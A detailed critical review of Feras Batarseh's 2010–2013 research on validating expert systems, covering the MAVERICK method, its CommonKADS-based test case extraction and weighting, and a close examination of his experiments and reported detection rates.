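# Feras A. Batarseh's early work on validating knowledge-based systems

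## How expert systems were tested before 2010

Between 2010 and 2015, the computer scientist Feras A. Batarseh studied how to check that expert systems and other knowledge-based systems give the right answers. He did most of this work with Avelino Gonzalez, his doctoral adviser at the University of Central Florida. He described its main result, a testing method named MAVERICK, in his dissertation, *Incremental Lifecycle Validation Of Knowledge-based Systems Through Commonkads* (2011). The problem was about thirty years old by then, and Gonzalez had been publishing on it since the 1990s.

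A knowledge-based system is a program that solves problems using explicitly stored knowledge. Its knowledge base stores this knowledge, often as if-then rules, and its inference engine applies it to each case. A knowledge engineer fills the knowledge base by interviewing people who know the subject, watching them work and collecting their past cases. When the knowledge comes from a human expert, the program is called an expert system. An early example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections. A physician entered the findings about a patient, and the inference engine worked through the relevant rules until it reached a diagnosis. Developers soon applied the same design to geology, computer configuration and faults in electrical equipment.

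Most developers got the inference engine ready-made and assumed that its vendor had tested it. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, a survey of the field, warned against this assumption for critical applications or newly released versions. Still, most of the testing effort went to the knowledge base. They argued that this testing is hard because an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of how a person reasons, and the software can run without errors while the model is wrong. Developers also tended to build expert systems for tasks that no program had handled before, so often nobody had specified the correct behavior in advance.

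### Rival definitions

Researchers divide the checking of expert systems into verification and validation, but they have never quite agreed on where one stops and the other starts. In 1987, O'Keefe and colleagues described verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". Alun Preece, who reviewed the evidence on testing methods in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, credits the wording to the software engineer Barry Boehm.

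The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defines validation as checking, during or at the end of development, whether a system satisfies its specified requirements. It defines verification as checking whether the product of each development phase meets the conditions set at the start of that phase. Preece instead uses "verification" for checking a system against its specified requirements, and "validation" for checking whether it meets the users' actual requirements, which the specification may have missed. The IEEE's validation is therefore close to Preece's verification. In an earlier workshop report, *Validation of knowledge-based systems* (1995), Preece treated verification as a part of validation.

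Batarseh wanted a definition that would guide a knowledge engineer. He found the slogan catchy but uninformative, and he objected that the IEEE had not written its definition with knowledge-based systems in mind. He adopted a definition from Gonzalez and colleagues, in which validation ensures that the system's output is equivalent to that of human experts "when given the same input". They define verification as ensuring that the system conforms to its specifications and that its knowledge base is consistent and complete. Validation involves running the system, which verification typically does not.

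An advantage of this definition is that it implies a test procedure, in which the program and an expert are given the same case and their answers are compared. The drawback is that the expert becomes the standard of truth. A co-author of the 1993 survey had helped to develop a personnel selection system, and its validation showed that in several test cases the human expert had missed or misread something while the system had made the correct decision. Taken literally, the expert-equivalence definition would count those cases against the system.

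### What each activity catches

A toy rule base for diagnosing a car shows why a developer needs both.

1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is not flat.
3. If the battery is flat, the alternator has failed.
4. If the alternator has failed, the battery is flat.
5. If the engine turns over briskly but does not start, the battery is flat.

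Rules 1 and 2 contradict each other, and rules 3 and 4 form a circle. A verification tool can find both faults by comparing the rules logically, with no knowledge of cars. It can also report that no rule covers an engine that does not turn over while the headlights stay bright. Rule 5 would pass all these checks because it conflicts with no other rule and leads to a usable conclusion. But a mechanic would reject it, because a flat battery cannot turn an engine briskly. To find that fault, someone has to run the case through the system and have an expert check the answer.

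Verification tools detect anomalies, which may or may not be errors. Suppose a developer adds a sixth rule, identical to rule 1 except for the extra condition that the car has stood unused for a month. The new rule is logically redundant, yet O'Keefe and O'Leary note that developers often write such rules deliberately, for example to reach the same conclusion with greater certainty. Large rule bases could also take a long time to check. One tool, KB-Reducer, needed 40 seconds of computing time for 30 rules and 10 hours for 370. Even so, by 1995 Preece described anomaly checking for simple rule bases as "reasonably mature", though validation was less settled.

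### Choosing the cases

The most common way to validate an expert system was to run test cases through it, each pairing an input with the answer an expert expects. MYCIN's validation was more elaborate. Ten "experts", including MYCIN itself, each worked through ten cases, and eight evaluators rated each of the hundred results as equivalent to what they would have done, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In evaluations of this kind, the evaluators aren't told which answers came from the machine, because some expect too much or too little of a computer. These evaluations also take so much of experts' time that developers normally run them only once, shortly before release.

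A good score means little if the test cases are badly chosen. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a system that predicts which firms will go bankrupt. Some 95 to 98% of American firms do not go bankrupt in a given year, so a program that always answered "solvent" would be right in at least 95% of a representative sample but would never find a bankruptcy. They argue that what matters is how well the cases cover the range of inputs the system will receive.

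Testing every possible case would be conclusive, but the number of cases grows quickly because it is the product of the number of values each input can take. Twenty yes-or-no questions give 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. An expert working forty hours a week and spending one minute on each combination would need more than eight years to supply the expected answers. Inputs measured on a continuous scale make the total larger, and each repair to the rules is a reason to run the cases again.

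### The framework of Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel

In the second half of the 1990s, Gonzalez, Rainer Knauf of Ilmenau Technical University in Germany, T. Abel and others developed a systematic method for validating rule-based systems. *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) describes it as a loop of five steps: generate test cases, run them, evaluate the answers, assess the system's validity, and refine the rules.

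The method represents the behavior that the domain requires as a relation R, a set of pairs that match each input with its acceptable outputs. The system's actual behavior is a second relation, S. Ideally, a validator would compare S with R directly, but nobody has access to R, so the method estimates it by pooling the knowledge of several experts. It assumes that the experts are omniscient collectively, but not necessarily individually.

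Generating test cases begins with identifying which outputs depend on which inputs, and the critical values at which an input can trigger a different output. If a car-diagnosis system treats every battery reading below 12 volts alike, a few readings on either side of 12 can represent all the others. If the headlights don't affect some output, they don't need to be varied when testing it. This analysis produces a "quasi-exhaustive" set of test cases (QUEST), which should reveal as much about the system's function as the exhaustive set would. Batarseh recounts that a year after proposing QUEST, Abel and colleagues conceded that even this set could be too large to use. They reduced it to a "reasonable" set (ReST), using criteria drawn from the domain, the users and the experts.

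The experts and the system then solve all the cases in the reasonable set. The organizers shuffle the solutions and remove the names, and each expert rates every solution, unknowingly including his or her own. The set needs to be small because of the workload. With five experts and 100 cases, the panel has to produce 500 solutions and up to 3,000 ratings.

The evaluation step turns the ratings into a validity between 0 and 1 for each test case. It is a weighted average, taken over the experts:

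validity = Σ (competence × certainty × rating) / Σ (competence × certainty)

Certainty is how sure the expert was of the rating. Competence is an estimate for that expert on that particular case. It falls if the expert answered "I don't know", gave low marks to his or her own anonymous solution, or received low marks from colleagues. Suppose three experts rate the system's answer 1, 1 and 0, with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and certainties of 1, 0.5 and 1. The weights are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the validity is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. The third expert's rating counts for less than it would in a plain average because the evidence suggests that he or she knows less about this case.

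For the validity assessment, Knauf and colleagues average these figures in several ways. A user may want one number for the whole system or one for each possible output, while a knowledge engineer needs one for each rule, averaged over the cases in which the system used that rule. The refinement is based on the averages for each rule. A rule that gives a final answer is "guilty" if, on the cases it handles, the experts rated some other solution higher than the system's. If they rated the same alternative best in all of those cases, it replaces the rule's conclusion. Otherwise the method splits the rule into several with narrower conditions. Rule 5 in the car example would be guilty if one mechanic answered "check the fuel supply" and the others agreed.

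Testers use the results to improve the rules and can then repeat the process with the better rule base, but the results do not affect which cases they choose. They reduce the cases to the quasi-exhaustive set, and then to the reasonable one, before testing the system, and they do not add cases when failures cluster in one part of the rule base. Batarseh describes an earlier adaptive method by Santos and colleagues, for knowledge bases built on probabilities, that added and deleted test cases as results came in. But the framework he inherited from his adviser fixed the selection in advance, and this was one of the two things he set out to change.

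### Which techniques found which faults

There was little evidence on how well these techniques worked. Preece found only five studies. In the most detailed, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota planted faults at the specification, design and implementation stages of a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing, then counted how many each technique found.

| Technique | Specification faults found | Design faults found | Implementation faults found |
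|---|---|---|---|
| Static verification (automatic anomaly checking) | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing (cases chosen to exercise each part of the system) | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing (cases chosen from the system's requirements) | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Test cases drawn from the requirements were best at finding faults from the early stages, while those drawn from the system's structure were best at finding faults from coding. This supports taking test cases from more than one stage of development, although results from a single small system cannot prove much. Preece adds that the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which makes the manual methods look better, and that the anomaly checker was primitive and could only compare rules two at a time.

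In a study by the American company SAIC on two nuclear-power systems, groups with a tool found almost twice as many planted faults as groups who inspected the rules by eye, and took 18% less time. At the University of Savoie, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet ran three tools on three faulty versions of a 207-rule aerospace system. One tool looked for redundancy and conflict, another looked for gaps, and the third generated test cases. Each tool reliably found only about a third of the faults or fewer, but together they always found at least 61%, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. Preece considered this the best evidence so far for combining techniques, but noted that three versions were too few for statistical confidence. He also pointed out that all five studies had tested only the finished system, not the models and designs that came before it.

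### CommonKADS

By the 1990s, CommonKADS was a standard way of producing those earlier models. It is a European method for developing knowledge-based systems, and it grew out of two projects that the European Community funded between 1983 and 1994. Kingston (2007) called it the most widely used non-proprietary method of its kind. Developers who follow it describe the future system in six models. *Evaluation of workbenches which support the CommonKADS methodology* (Kingston, Doheny and Filby, 1995) illustrates these partly with a restaurant kitchen. The organization model covers the structure, processes and resources of the business. The task model breaks a process such as preparing a meal into steps, with their inputs and outputs. The agent model lists who carries out the steps (a chef, a waiter, a manager or a program) and what abilities they need, and the communication model records what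 passes between them. The knowledge model, which Kingston and colleagues call the expertise model, contains the facts and reasoning steps the task requires. The design model sets out how to turn all this into a working program.

Batarseh slightly overstated the case when he wrote that none of the six CommonKADS models discusses or supports validation. Two of the method's developers, Schreiber and Wielinga, describe a refinement stage in which the knowledge engineer simulates the knowledge model, and they recommend collecting typical scenarios partly for use in validation. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh (2011) list "validation by scenarios" at the same stage, as an exercise on paper. Batarseh himself reports that one of the method's feasibility worksheets includes the question of how to test for validity and quality. But CommonKADS prescribed no step in which a developer runs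 the system on test cases and compares its answers with an expert's. According to the CommonKADS *Basics* page, the method focuses on the early stages of development.

Checking also seems most cost-effective in those early stages. Batarseh cites two studies of three conventional software projects, in which finding errors early saved 20 to 28% of the cost of verification and validation when that work began in the coding phase, and 92 to 100% when it began with the requirements.

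## MAVERICK: validation at every stage of development, 2010 to 2011

Batarseh combined the idea of starting validation with the first CommonKADS worksheets, before anyone had written a program, with that of using the results of each round of testing to help decide what to test next. Batarseh, Gonzalez and Knauf (2010), in *Validation Of Knowledge-Based Systems Through Commonkads*, named the method MAVERICK, for "Method for Automated Validation Embedded into the Reusable and Incremental CommonKADS". They presented it in September 2010 at a workshop in Ilmenau, Germany, whose papers appear in CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the IWK2010 Workshops* (2010). The six-page paper already covers how to extract test cases from CommonKADS and how to reduce their number. Batarseh set out the full procedure in his dissertation the following year.

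Batarseh hypothesized that a minimal set of test cases, chosen using earlier results and built into an incremental lifecycle model, would validate a knowledge-based system more effectively and efficiently than existing methods. He planned to judge effectiveness by seeding errors in a system and counting how many the tests exposed, and efficiency by comparing the time and labor required with those of other methods.

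Batarseh wrote that nobody had done this before, although his own review of the field describes precedents for the parts. Lee and O'Keefe had applied the spiral model, in which developers repeat the same stages, to expert systems and had included testing in it. A tool called DIVER searched the knowledge base for inconsistencies on each turn of the spiral. Santos and colleagues had already chosen test cases adaptively. MAVERICK was new in combining these ideas and attaching them to CommonKADS.

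Batarseh preferred to extend an established lifecycle model because a new one would have been untested. He rejected DESIRE, a framework for systems made of interacting components, because it placed little emphasis on domain requirements, which he considered the closest thing a developer has to the real world. Another candidate, KBSDLC, already had a validation stage but worked only for small systems and prototypes.

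### The seven steps

MAVERICK has seven steps:

1. Extract test cases from the organization, task and agent models.
2. Extract test cases from the knowledge and communication models.
3. Inspect these five models for mistakes ("analysis validation").
4. Extract test cases from the design model.
5. Inspect the design ("design validation").
6. Build the system in rounds.
7. In each round, run a selection of the test cases and repair what fails.

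Batarseh groups these steps into three phases: test case extraction (steps 1, 2 and 4), inspection (steps 3 and 5) and context-based test case reduction, or CBTCR (steps 6 and 7).

A test case written from the first worksheet cannot be run until step 6, when there is first a program to test. Until then, only the inspections can catch mistakes. The savings from finding errors early, a large part of Batarseh's argument for lifecycle validation, therefore depend much more on the inspections than on the test cases. But reading through the worksheets is not quite validation under the definition he had adopted, because nobody runs the system.

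### Turning worksheets into test cases

Each test case is a record with ten fields: an identification number, a short description, the CommonKADS model it came from, the setup, the inputs, the steps for running it, the expected answer, the system's actual answer, an importance score and a count of how often testers have run it.

Batarseh illustrates the extraction with a simple system for a bank that requires an initial deposit of at least $200 to open an account. Three test cases cover this requirement, with deposits of less than $200, exactly $200 and more than $200. The second case would expose a program that wrongly required more than $200.

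For the first case, the tester fills in the registration screen and deposits $100. The system should display a message that the account could not be opened. In Batarseh's example, it accepts the deposit and displays no message, so the test fails. The engineer has to correct the system and run the case again.

The guidelines specify which parts of each model should produce test cases.

| CommonKADS model | Source of the test cases | What they check |
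|---|---|---|
| Organization | Links between tasks, the people who perform them and the knowledge they need | Whether each person can reach the right tasks and documents |
| Task | Inputs, and conditions that must hold before or after a task | Whether the system enforces the conditions |
| Agent | Each agent's role and permissions | Security and access |
| Knowledge | Scenarios, reasoning steps and the objects in the domain | Whether the system's knowledge is right |
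| Communication | Messages between agents, and constraints on them | Whether each message arrives with the right content |
| Design | Connections between subsystems | Whether the subsystems work together |

Some worksheets produce no test cases because they only describe the organization or help the engineer choose hardware and software. Others produce many, such as those in the communication model, where every send or receive operation needs at least one test case. If a bank teller has to notify management of a new loan, a tester submits a loan and checks that the message reaches the right employee.

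Batarseh argues that test cases drawn from all six models should cover the whole system, because the models contain everything needed to build it. This holds only if the models are complete and correct. If the engineer misheard the expert and wrote down a minimum deposit of $100, the test case would contain the same mistake, and a faulty system would pass. If the engineer left the requirement out, there would be no test case for it. The guidelines do encourage engineers to add cases when the expert thinks they are necessary.

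Many of the extracted cases also test conformity to the specification rather than expertise, such as whether a teller can open a document or whether the system refuses a small deposit. Testing conformity is verification by Batarseh's own definitions. The system is compared with an expert's judgment mainly in the cases from the knowledge model.

### Inspection

The inspections are manual. The expert reads the worksheets because the knowledge engineer, who wrote them, may have misunderstood the organization or its tasks, and the two correct any mistakes together. They also examine the diagrams, which give a better overall view of each model, and compare them with the worksheets for consistency. Finally, they check the test cases for gaps and redundancies.

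The first inspection takes place once five of the models are finished. Batarseh did not schedule one after the organization, task and agent models because those mainly serve managerial decisions and contribute less to the final program. The second inspection covers the design model, especially the diagram of the system's structure, just before programming starts.

Batarseh says that alternating extraction and inspection in this way helps because an engineer who has just finished a model still remembers it well and is less likely to forget a test case. He calls the phase a "sanity check" but does not develop it much further. The guidelines specify what the expert and engineer should compare but include no procedure for scoring what they find.

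### Choosing the cases for each round

CBTCR limits the number of test cases the engineer runs in each round. "Context" means the current state of testing, and Batarseh's stated aim was to increase testing of the model that had failed most in the previous round. When Batarseh and Gonzalez published the method in an IEEE journal in 2013, they presented this use of earlier results as its most important feature.

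The procedure starts with a score for each test case:

local importance = (dependency + domain importance + criticality + occurrence) / 4

The expert and the engineer rate each of the four factors from 1 to 5. Dependency is how much the case's model relies on other models. The organization model gets 1 because it comes first, and the design model gets 5 because it builds on all the others. Domain importance is how closely the case relates to the system's main subject, criticality is how much the organization depends on the task, and occurrence is how often the task comes up.

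The dependency ratings are open to question because they favor test cases from the last model, even though a mistake in the first model can spread to all the later ones, which was the reason for validating early. Batarseh also did not keep strictly to the scale. For the housing system in his experiments, he rated four cases that check the activity log at 0, 0, 0 and 2. Their local importance was 0.5, on a scale that should start at 1.

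Local importance stays the same unless someone revises the ratings. The part that changes with the results is the model weight, a number from 1 to 10 that starts at 5 for every model. Multiplying the two gives the ranking:

global importance = local importance × model weight

In Batarseh's example, test case 10 belongs to the task model and has a local importance of 5, and test case 50 belongs to the design model and has a local importance of 2. If the task model's weight is 3 and the design model's is 8, the test cases' global importances are 5 × 3 = 15 and 2 × 8 = 16. Case 50 goes first, although the expert and engineer considered it much less important.

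In each round, the engineer builds or refines the system, and a Java program called the CBTCR tool picks the test cases at the top of the ranking. The engineer runs them and compares the answers with the expected ones. The tool then recalculates the model weights and re-sorts the list. It sets aside the cases that passed, unless a later change affects them, and marks the failed ones so that the engineer runs them again before validation ends. Testing stops when every model reaches a weight of 10.

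MAVERICK automates only the arithmetic, the sorting and the selection, despite the word "automated" in its name. People still have to write and rate the test cases, run them, judge the answers and repair the system.

### Which way the weights move

The rule for updating the weights contradicts itself. Batarseh describes the weight as a measure of assurance, or how confident the engineer can be that the system represents the model correctly. In his example, if 30% of a model's test cases give incorrect results, its weight becomes 7. A model with more failures would get a lower weight, which would move its remaining test cases down the ranking.

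Suppose 10% of the design model's cases and 60% of the task model's cases have failed, and each model has an untested case with a local importance of 4. Following the example, the weights are 9 for the design model and 4 for the task model, so the global importances are 36 and 16. The design case is tested first even though the task model's cases failed six times as often, which is the opposite of what Batarseh wanted.

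The formula printed beside the example is "100 - (percentage of successful test case)/10". Taken literally, it gives 93 for a 70% success rate, which is far off the scale. He probably meant (100 − 70) / 10, which gives 3. This changes the weights in the example to 1 and 6 and the global importances to 4 and 24, so the task case goes first, as it should. But then a weight of 10 means that no test case has succeeded, so it cannot be the signal to stop.

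Using one number as both a measure of assurance and a multiplier of importance creates a conflict, because successful tests should raise the measure but lower the multiplier.

An appendix to the dissertation lists how the tool ranked all 188 test cases for the housing system in each of five rounds. The weights there run from 0 to 100 and start at 50.

| Model, as coded in the tool | Test cases | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
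|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 11 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Task | 6 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 50 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Knowledge | 156 | 50 | 87 | 71 | 64 | 48 |
| Communication | 6 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

No test case has the code for the design model, and some codes do not match the text. For example, Batarseh describes cases 16 to 19 as coming from the task model, but the tool lists them under the agent model.

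After the first round, every weight in the table equals 100 minus the percentage of that model's test cases that had passed so far, rounded down. At the start of round 2, for example, 21 of the 156 knowledge cases (13%) had passed, so the weight was 87. The tool's weights therefore fell as tests passed, which matches the corrected formula but contradicts both the 30% example and the rule to stop at 10.

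This changed the order of testing. Ranking by local importance alone would have filled nearly all of the first six rounds with knowledge cases and left the communication cases until the seventh. The tool selected the communication cases in round 3 because the knowledge model's weight had dropped to 71, while the communication model's was 100.

But the communication model had reached a weight of 100 only because nobody had tested it yet. The tool's calculation treats an untested case like a failed one, so a model with ten passes would get a weight of 50 whether its other ten cases had failed or had not been run. The appendix also lists every case from a completed round as a pass, including several that Batarseh credits with exposing errors, though he may have updated the results after making repairs. The recorded weights therefore change only with how much of each model he had tested, and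 there is no example of the tool concentrating tests on a model because it had failed.

The same arithmetic undermines the claim to reduce the number of test cases. A model's weight reaches 0 only when all its cases have passed. Reaching 0 for every model would require running all 188 cases, so the method would improve their order but not reduce their number. Batarseh ran fewer cases because he stopped before the stopping rule allowed, after five rounds of 25 cases, or about two-thirds of the set. At the start of the last round, just over half of the knowledge cases had passed.

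The appendix and the chapter on the experiments also differ on which cases he ran in round 5. The appendix marks cases 112 to 136, which all come from the knowledge model and ranked highest among the untested cases, with a global importance of 228. The chapter lists cases 1 to 9, 20 to 23, 112 to 120 and 186 to 188. The ranking cannot have produced the chapter's list, because cases 20 to 23, the log checks, had a global importance of 28. The difference affects the results because Batarseh credits cases 1 and 187, which are not among those the appendix marks, with finding an error each in that round.

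### How many cases to run

The tool also recommends how many test cases to run in each round:

cases per round = (number of test cases − number of rules) / project size

Project size is the number of modules in the design model. The housing system had 188 test cases, 40 rules and 6 modules, which gives (188 − 40) / 6 = 24.7, rounded to 25. The engineer can choose another number.

Batarseh justified the formula by saying that its result would be larger than the number of rules and the number of modules, but smaller than the number of test cases. His own system does not satisfy this, because the result is 25 and the system has 40 rules. With 40 rules and 6 modules, the result exceeds the number of rules only if there are more than 280 test cases.

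He also expected the number of cases per round to increase with the size of the system, but in the formula, adding rules or modules lowers it. If test cases, rules and modules all grow in proportion, the number stays the same. A system ten times as large, with 1,880 test cases, 400 rules and 60 modules, would still get 25 cases per round. Running each case once would take 76 rounds, compared with 8 for the housing system.

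## What the experiments showed, 2011 to 2013

Batarseh tried out MAVERICK on one small program, which assigns rental homes to applicants in the Netherlands. He took the example and many worksheets and diagrams from the CommonKADS textbook, and wrote the program in Java. A data typist enters the applications and the available homes, an assigner matches them, and an editor publishes the results in a magazine.

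The program sorts applicants into four income groups, five family sizes and four age groups, and its 40 rules use these to choose a home. A person living alone, for example, gets a home in the smallest size class, and the lowest income group gets the lowest rent. If no home fits, the program assigns the closest match among those left.

Of the 188 test cases, 150 each enter one applicant, and together they cover every combination of five incomes, six family sizes and five ages. Many of these cases test the same rules, because the program distinguishes only 80 kinds of applicant (4 × 5 × 4). The other 38 check things like logins, messages and the activity log.

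Validation compares a program's answers with those of experts, and this example offered few expert answers. According to the feasibility worksheet, which Batarseh copied from the textbook, there was "no real expertise in this domain", which was an advantage because it reduced the risk of running short of experts. In case 34, the applicant is an 18-year-old living alone on a low income. The expected answer is that the program should evaluate the applicant according to expert knowledge and assign a home. It does not specify which home, so the tester had to decide that while running the case. The smallest size class goes up to 600 square meters. Batarseh presumably meant square feet, and a Dutch housing official would probably have noticed the mistake.

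### Twenty errors of his own

Batarseh first ran all 188 cases on the intact program and found no errors. He then planted 20 errors: three in the worksheets, three in the diagrams, one in the design, and 13 in the code and rules. He left out MAVERICK's inspections to measure the test cases alone. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the inspection stage, even though the savings from finding errors early depend mainly on it.

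In five rounds of 25 cases he found 18 of the 20 errors: 13 in the first round, one in the second, two in the third, none in the fourth and two in the fifth. He missed a wrong reasoning step in a diagram and a misplaced component in the design model, and suggested that the inspections might have caught both.

Batarseh planted the worksheet and diagram errors after finishing the program and the test cases. A test case can expose such an error only if the error has also reached the program, and he says that the two he missed had not directly affected the rules. In a real project, the worksheet mistake would come first and could carry over into the test case as well. The experiment avoided this weakness of the method.

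The experiments also provide little evidence on whether it helps to choose test cases using earlier results. Batarseh found 13 of the 18 errors in the first round, when the tool had no earlier results and ranked the cases by their ratings alone. He found four of the other five sooner than he would have with a ranking by ratings alone. Cases 184 and 185 exposed wrong access rights in the third round instead of the seventh. Cases 1 and 187 each exposed an error in the fifth round, instead of the eighth for case 1 and the seventh for case 187. But the recorded weights do not explain why the tool chose cases 1 and 187. It promoted cases 184 and 185 because nobody had yet tested their model, and taking a few cases from each model would have had the same effect.

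No experiment compared CBTCR with random selection or a fixed order, although the comparison would have taken little work. Batarseh could have run all 188 cases on the faulty program, noted which ones failed, and worked out how soon each method would have reached them. Random selection might have done well. If any one of five cases can expose an error, a random 125 of the 188 would miss all five less than 1% of the time, and many errors in the rules affect more than five cases.

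### Eighty errors from seven students

In the second experiment, seven students at the University of Central Florida each received a copy of the program and a short presentation on how it worked. They planted 80 errors and sent descriptions of them to a third party, who withheld the descriptions from Batarseh until he had finished testing. He found 60 of the errors (75%). This is better evidence than the first experiment, in which he planted the errors himself.

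| Who planted the errors | Planted | Found | Missed and later ruled out | Missed and counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (doctoral student) | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Blue (doctoral student) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow (doctoral student) | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| White (doctoral student) | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Orange (undergraduate) | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown (undergraduate) | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (undergraduate) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
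| Batarseh | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 17 | 5 |

It is unclear how many cases he ran on each student's copy. He reports that cases 144, 159 and 162 each exposed one error, and none of these three cases was among the 125 in the first experiment. The second experiment therefore cannot show that a reduced set of cases was enough.

The test cases also do not fully explain how the errors were found. Batarseh credits case 2 with finding six of the orange student's errors, including rules that refer to a nonexistent income group and changes that let several applicants receive the same home. As written, case 2 checks only whether the assigner can open the assignment screen, and the program would pass it with all six errors in place. Batarseh presumably noticed them because he had written the program, knew that his copy contained errors and looked further than the case required.

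### How 78% became 94%

Over both experiments, Batarseh found 78 of 100 errors. His official result is 94%, because he excluded 17 of the 22 missed errors. He ruled these "not legitimate" because seven were verification errors and ten were syntax errors. That left 83 errors, of which he had found 78.

Batarseh argued that MAVERICK is strictly a validation method, so it would be unfair to count errors it was not designed to find. This is partly fair, because some of the excluded changes had no effect, such as changing a capital letter to lowercase where the program ignores case. But he had told the students that they could plant "redundant rules" and "inconsistent logic", which are standard verification errors.

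A more serious problem is that he removed only errors he had missed. If he had also ruled out the same share of those he found (17 out of 22, or 77%), about 18 of the 78 would remain, and 18 out of 23 is 78% again. Nobody knows what the right share would be, because he did not apply the test to them. The errors themselves suggest that the classification depended on the outcome:

- The brown student deleted a rule, and Batarseh missed it. He excluded it as a verification error because a missing rule makes the knowledge base incomplete. The grey student also deleted a rule. Batarseh found that one and counted it as a success.
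- The yellow student changed a value of 50 in an array to 4. Batarseh missed this and excluded it as "not a real error". The orange student changed the same kind of value to 5. Batarseh found that one, explained that it let several applicants receive the same home, and counted it.
- The grey student made a loop start at the second item. By Batarseh's own account, this makes the program skip the first applicant, yet he excluded it as a syntax error.

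He also counted four errors that he had found by compiling or running the program, without any test case. Without them, he would have found 74 of 79 errors, which is still 94%. In one of the four, the white student had replaced && in a rule with &. In Java, both give the same answer when they join two simple comparisons, so neither compiling nor running the program should have revealed the change.

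Batarseh's record of the blue student's copy also contradicts itself. The student swapped two counters, and Batarseh's table lists this error as missed. He later excluded it as a syntax error. But in his notes on the errors he found in that copy, he says he detected the swap with case 10. One rule change that the table lists as found doesn't match any description in those notes.

Batarseh accepted that he should have found the remaining five errors. He described the three from students as very minor and hard to reach, but they do not look minor:

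- The yellow student's change gave every applicant the income of the first one on the list. The 150 combination cases could not reveal this because each enters only one applicant.
- The blue student's change affected only families of exactly eight people. Three of the cases that the tool ranks for the first round have such a family, so the tool had not overlooked this part of the program. The loosely worded expected answers may have let a wrong home pass.
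- The red student replaced "and" with "or" across the lines that set the rent from income and age. With "or" in all of these rules, every applicant would end up in the highest rent class.

### The confidence intervals

Batarseh calculated 95% confidence intervals for both rates with the standard formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the detection rate and n the number of errors. This gives 70 to 86% for the full set and 89 to 99% for the reduced one. He concluded that there was "confidence up to 99%" that MAVERICK would reach 94% on similar systems. But 99% is the detection rate at the upper end of the interval, and the confidence level is 95%. The interval also cannot account for differences between systems, because he tested only one.

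The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but they were not. The orange student made the same change to four rules, and Batarseh counted each one, although he noted that the four errors were the same. The detection rate also varied between students, from 38% for yellow to 93% for orange. If the seven students are treated as the sample instead of their 80 errors, the average detection rate is 69%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47 to 91%, and even this estimate would apply only to this program and this tester.

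### Time compared with two other methods

In the third experiment, Batarseh validated the housing system with MAVERICK and two older methods, EMBODY and VIVA. Validation took him 38 hours with MAVERICK, 47 with EMBODY and 49 with VIVA. Including development, the totals were 93, 97 and 106 hours.

Lockwood and Chen published EMBODY in 1995. In EMBODY, the knowledge engineer charts the expert's reasoning, checks the charts for gaps and redundancies while drawing them, and generates the rules from the charts. Most of the checking therefore happens before there is a program to run.

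*The VIVA Method* (Wells, 1993) describes VIVA, which came from a European project still under way at the time. The engineer lists everything produced in building a system, from the requirements and the knowledge model to the code, and records how these products are connected. A piece of code, for example, should implement a particular part of the design. The engineer then writes down the properties that each product and connection should have. The engineer can test some properties directly, such as whether a rule contradicts itself, but others need a testable substitute. "Acceptable to users" might become a requirement that more than 80 out of 100 users say the system is acceptable. The resulting list is the specification the engineer checks the system against.

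Wells called the method "in its infancy" and left the tools and techniques for this last check to future work. The dissertation cites no later description of VIVA, so the 16 hours that Batarseh recorded for the check probably reflect his own idea of how to do it. In the second chapter he lists EMBODY among the methods that had not been tested or evaluated, but in the seventh he calls both rivals successful methods that people had used before.

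One person did all the work, used each method once and had invented one of them. A difference of 9 or 11 hours could easily come from his familiarity with MAVERICK or with the housing system. He assumed that programming would take 32 hours with every method, so the totals are partly estimates. He spent 11 of MAVERICK's 38 hours typing test cases into the tool's spreadsheet and only 8 running them.

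Batarseh did not compare how many errors the three methods found. He thought this would be unfair because only MAVERICK relied on CommonKADS, and he wrote that no validation method had ever used it. But Wells had designed VIVA to work with any development method, and one of his examples is a CommonKADS knowledge model. An earlier workshop had proposed a suitable experiment, in which developers would try a tool on ready-made systems with seeded errors (*Expert system verification and validation study. ES V/V guidelines/workshop conference summary*). Without such a comparison, 38 hours might mean that MAVERICK was more efficient or less thorough.

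He also excluded the other methods based on test cases, which were the most similar to MAVERICK, because he had already written one set of cases and could not write another without bias. That concern was reasonable, but he could have tried a different selection procedure on the same 188 cases.

Batarseh acknowledged some of these limits. He wrote that he could not claim MAVERICK was better than previous methods without comparing it with all of them, and he recommended trying it on larger systems and in industry. He also found that CBTCR works best when the models have similar numbers of test cases, but in the housing system, most test cases came from the knowledge model. The tool's overall validity percentage was misleading at some stages because it weighted all models equally, regardless of how many test cases they had. He nevertheless concluded that the 94% supported his hypothesis.

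### The two papers of 2013

Batarseh and Gonzalez published their IEEE journal paper on the method in May 2013. In the abstract, they credit the selected test cases with "effective system coverage" and mention an evaluation, but give no detection rate, neither the 94% nor the 78%.

In the second paper, *Context-Assisted Test Cases Reduction For Cloud Validation*, Batarseh, Gonzalez and Knauf (2013) applied the idea to cloud computing and named the new version CATCR. As in CBTCR, the results of one round of testing help select the cases for the next. They tested it on Amazon's cloud with a Java validation tool. The work may be as old as the dissertation, since a version they later posted online (Batarseh, Gonzalez and Knauf, 2020) has a writing date of May 25, 2011.

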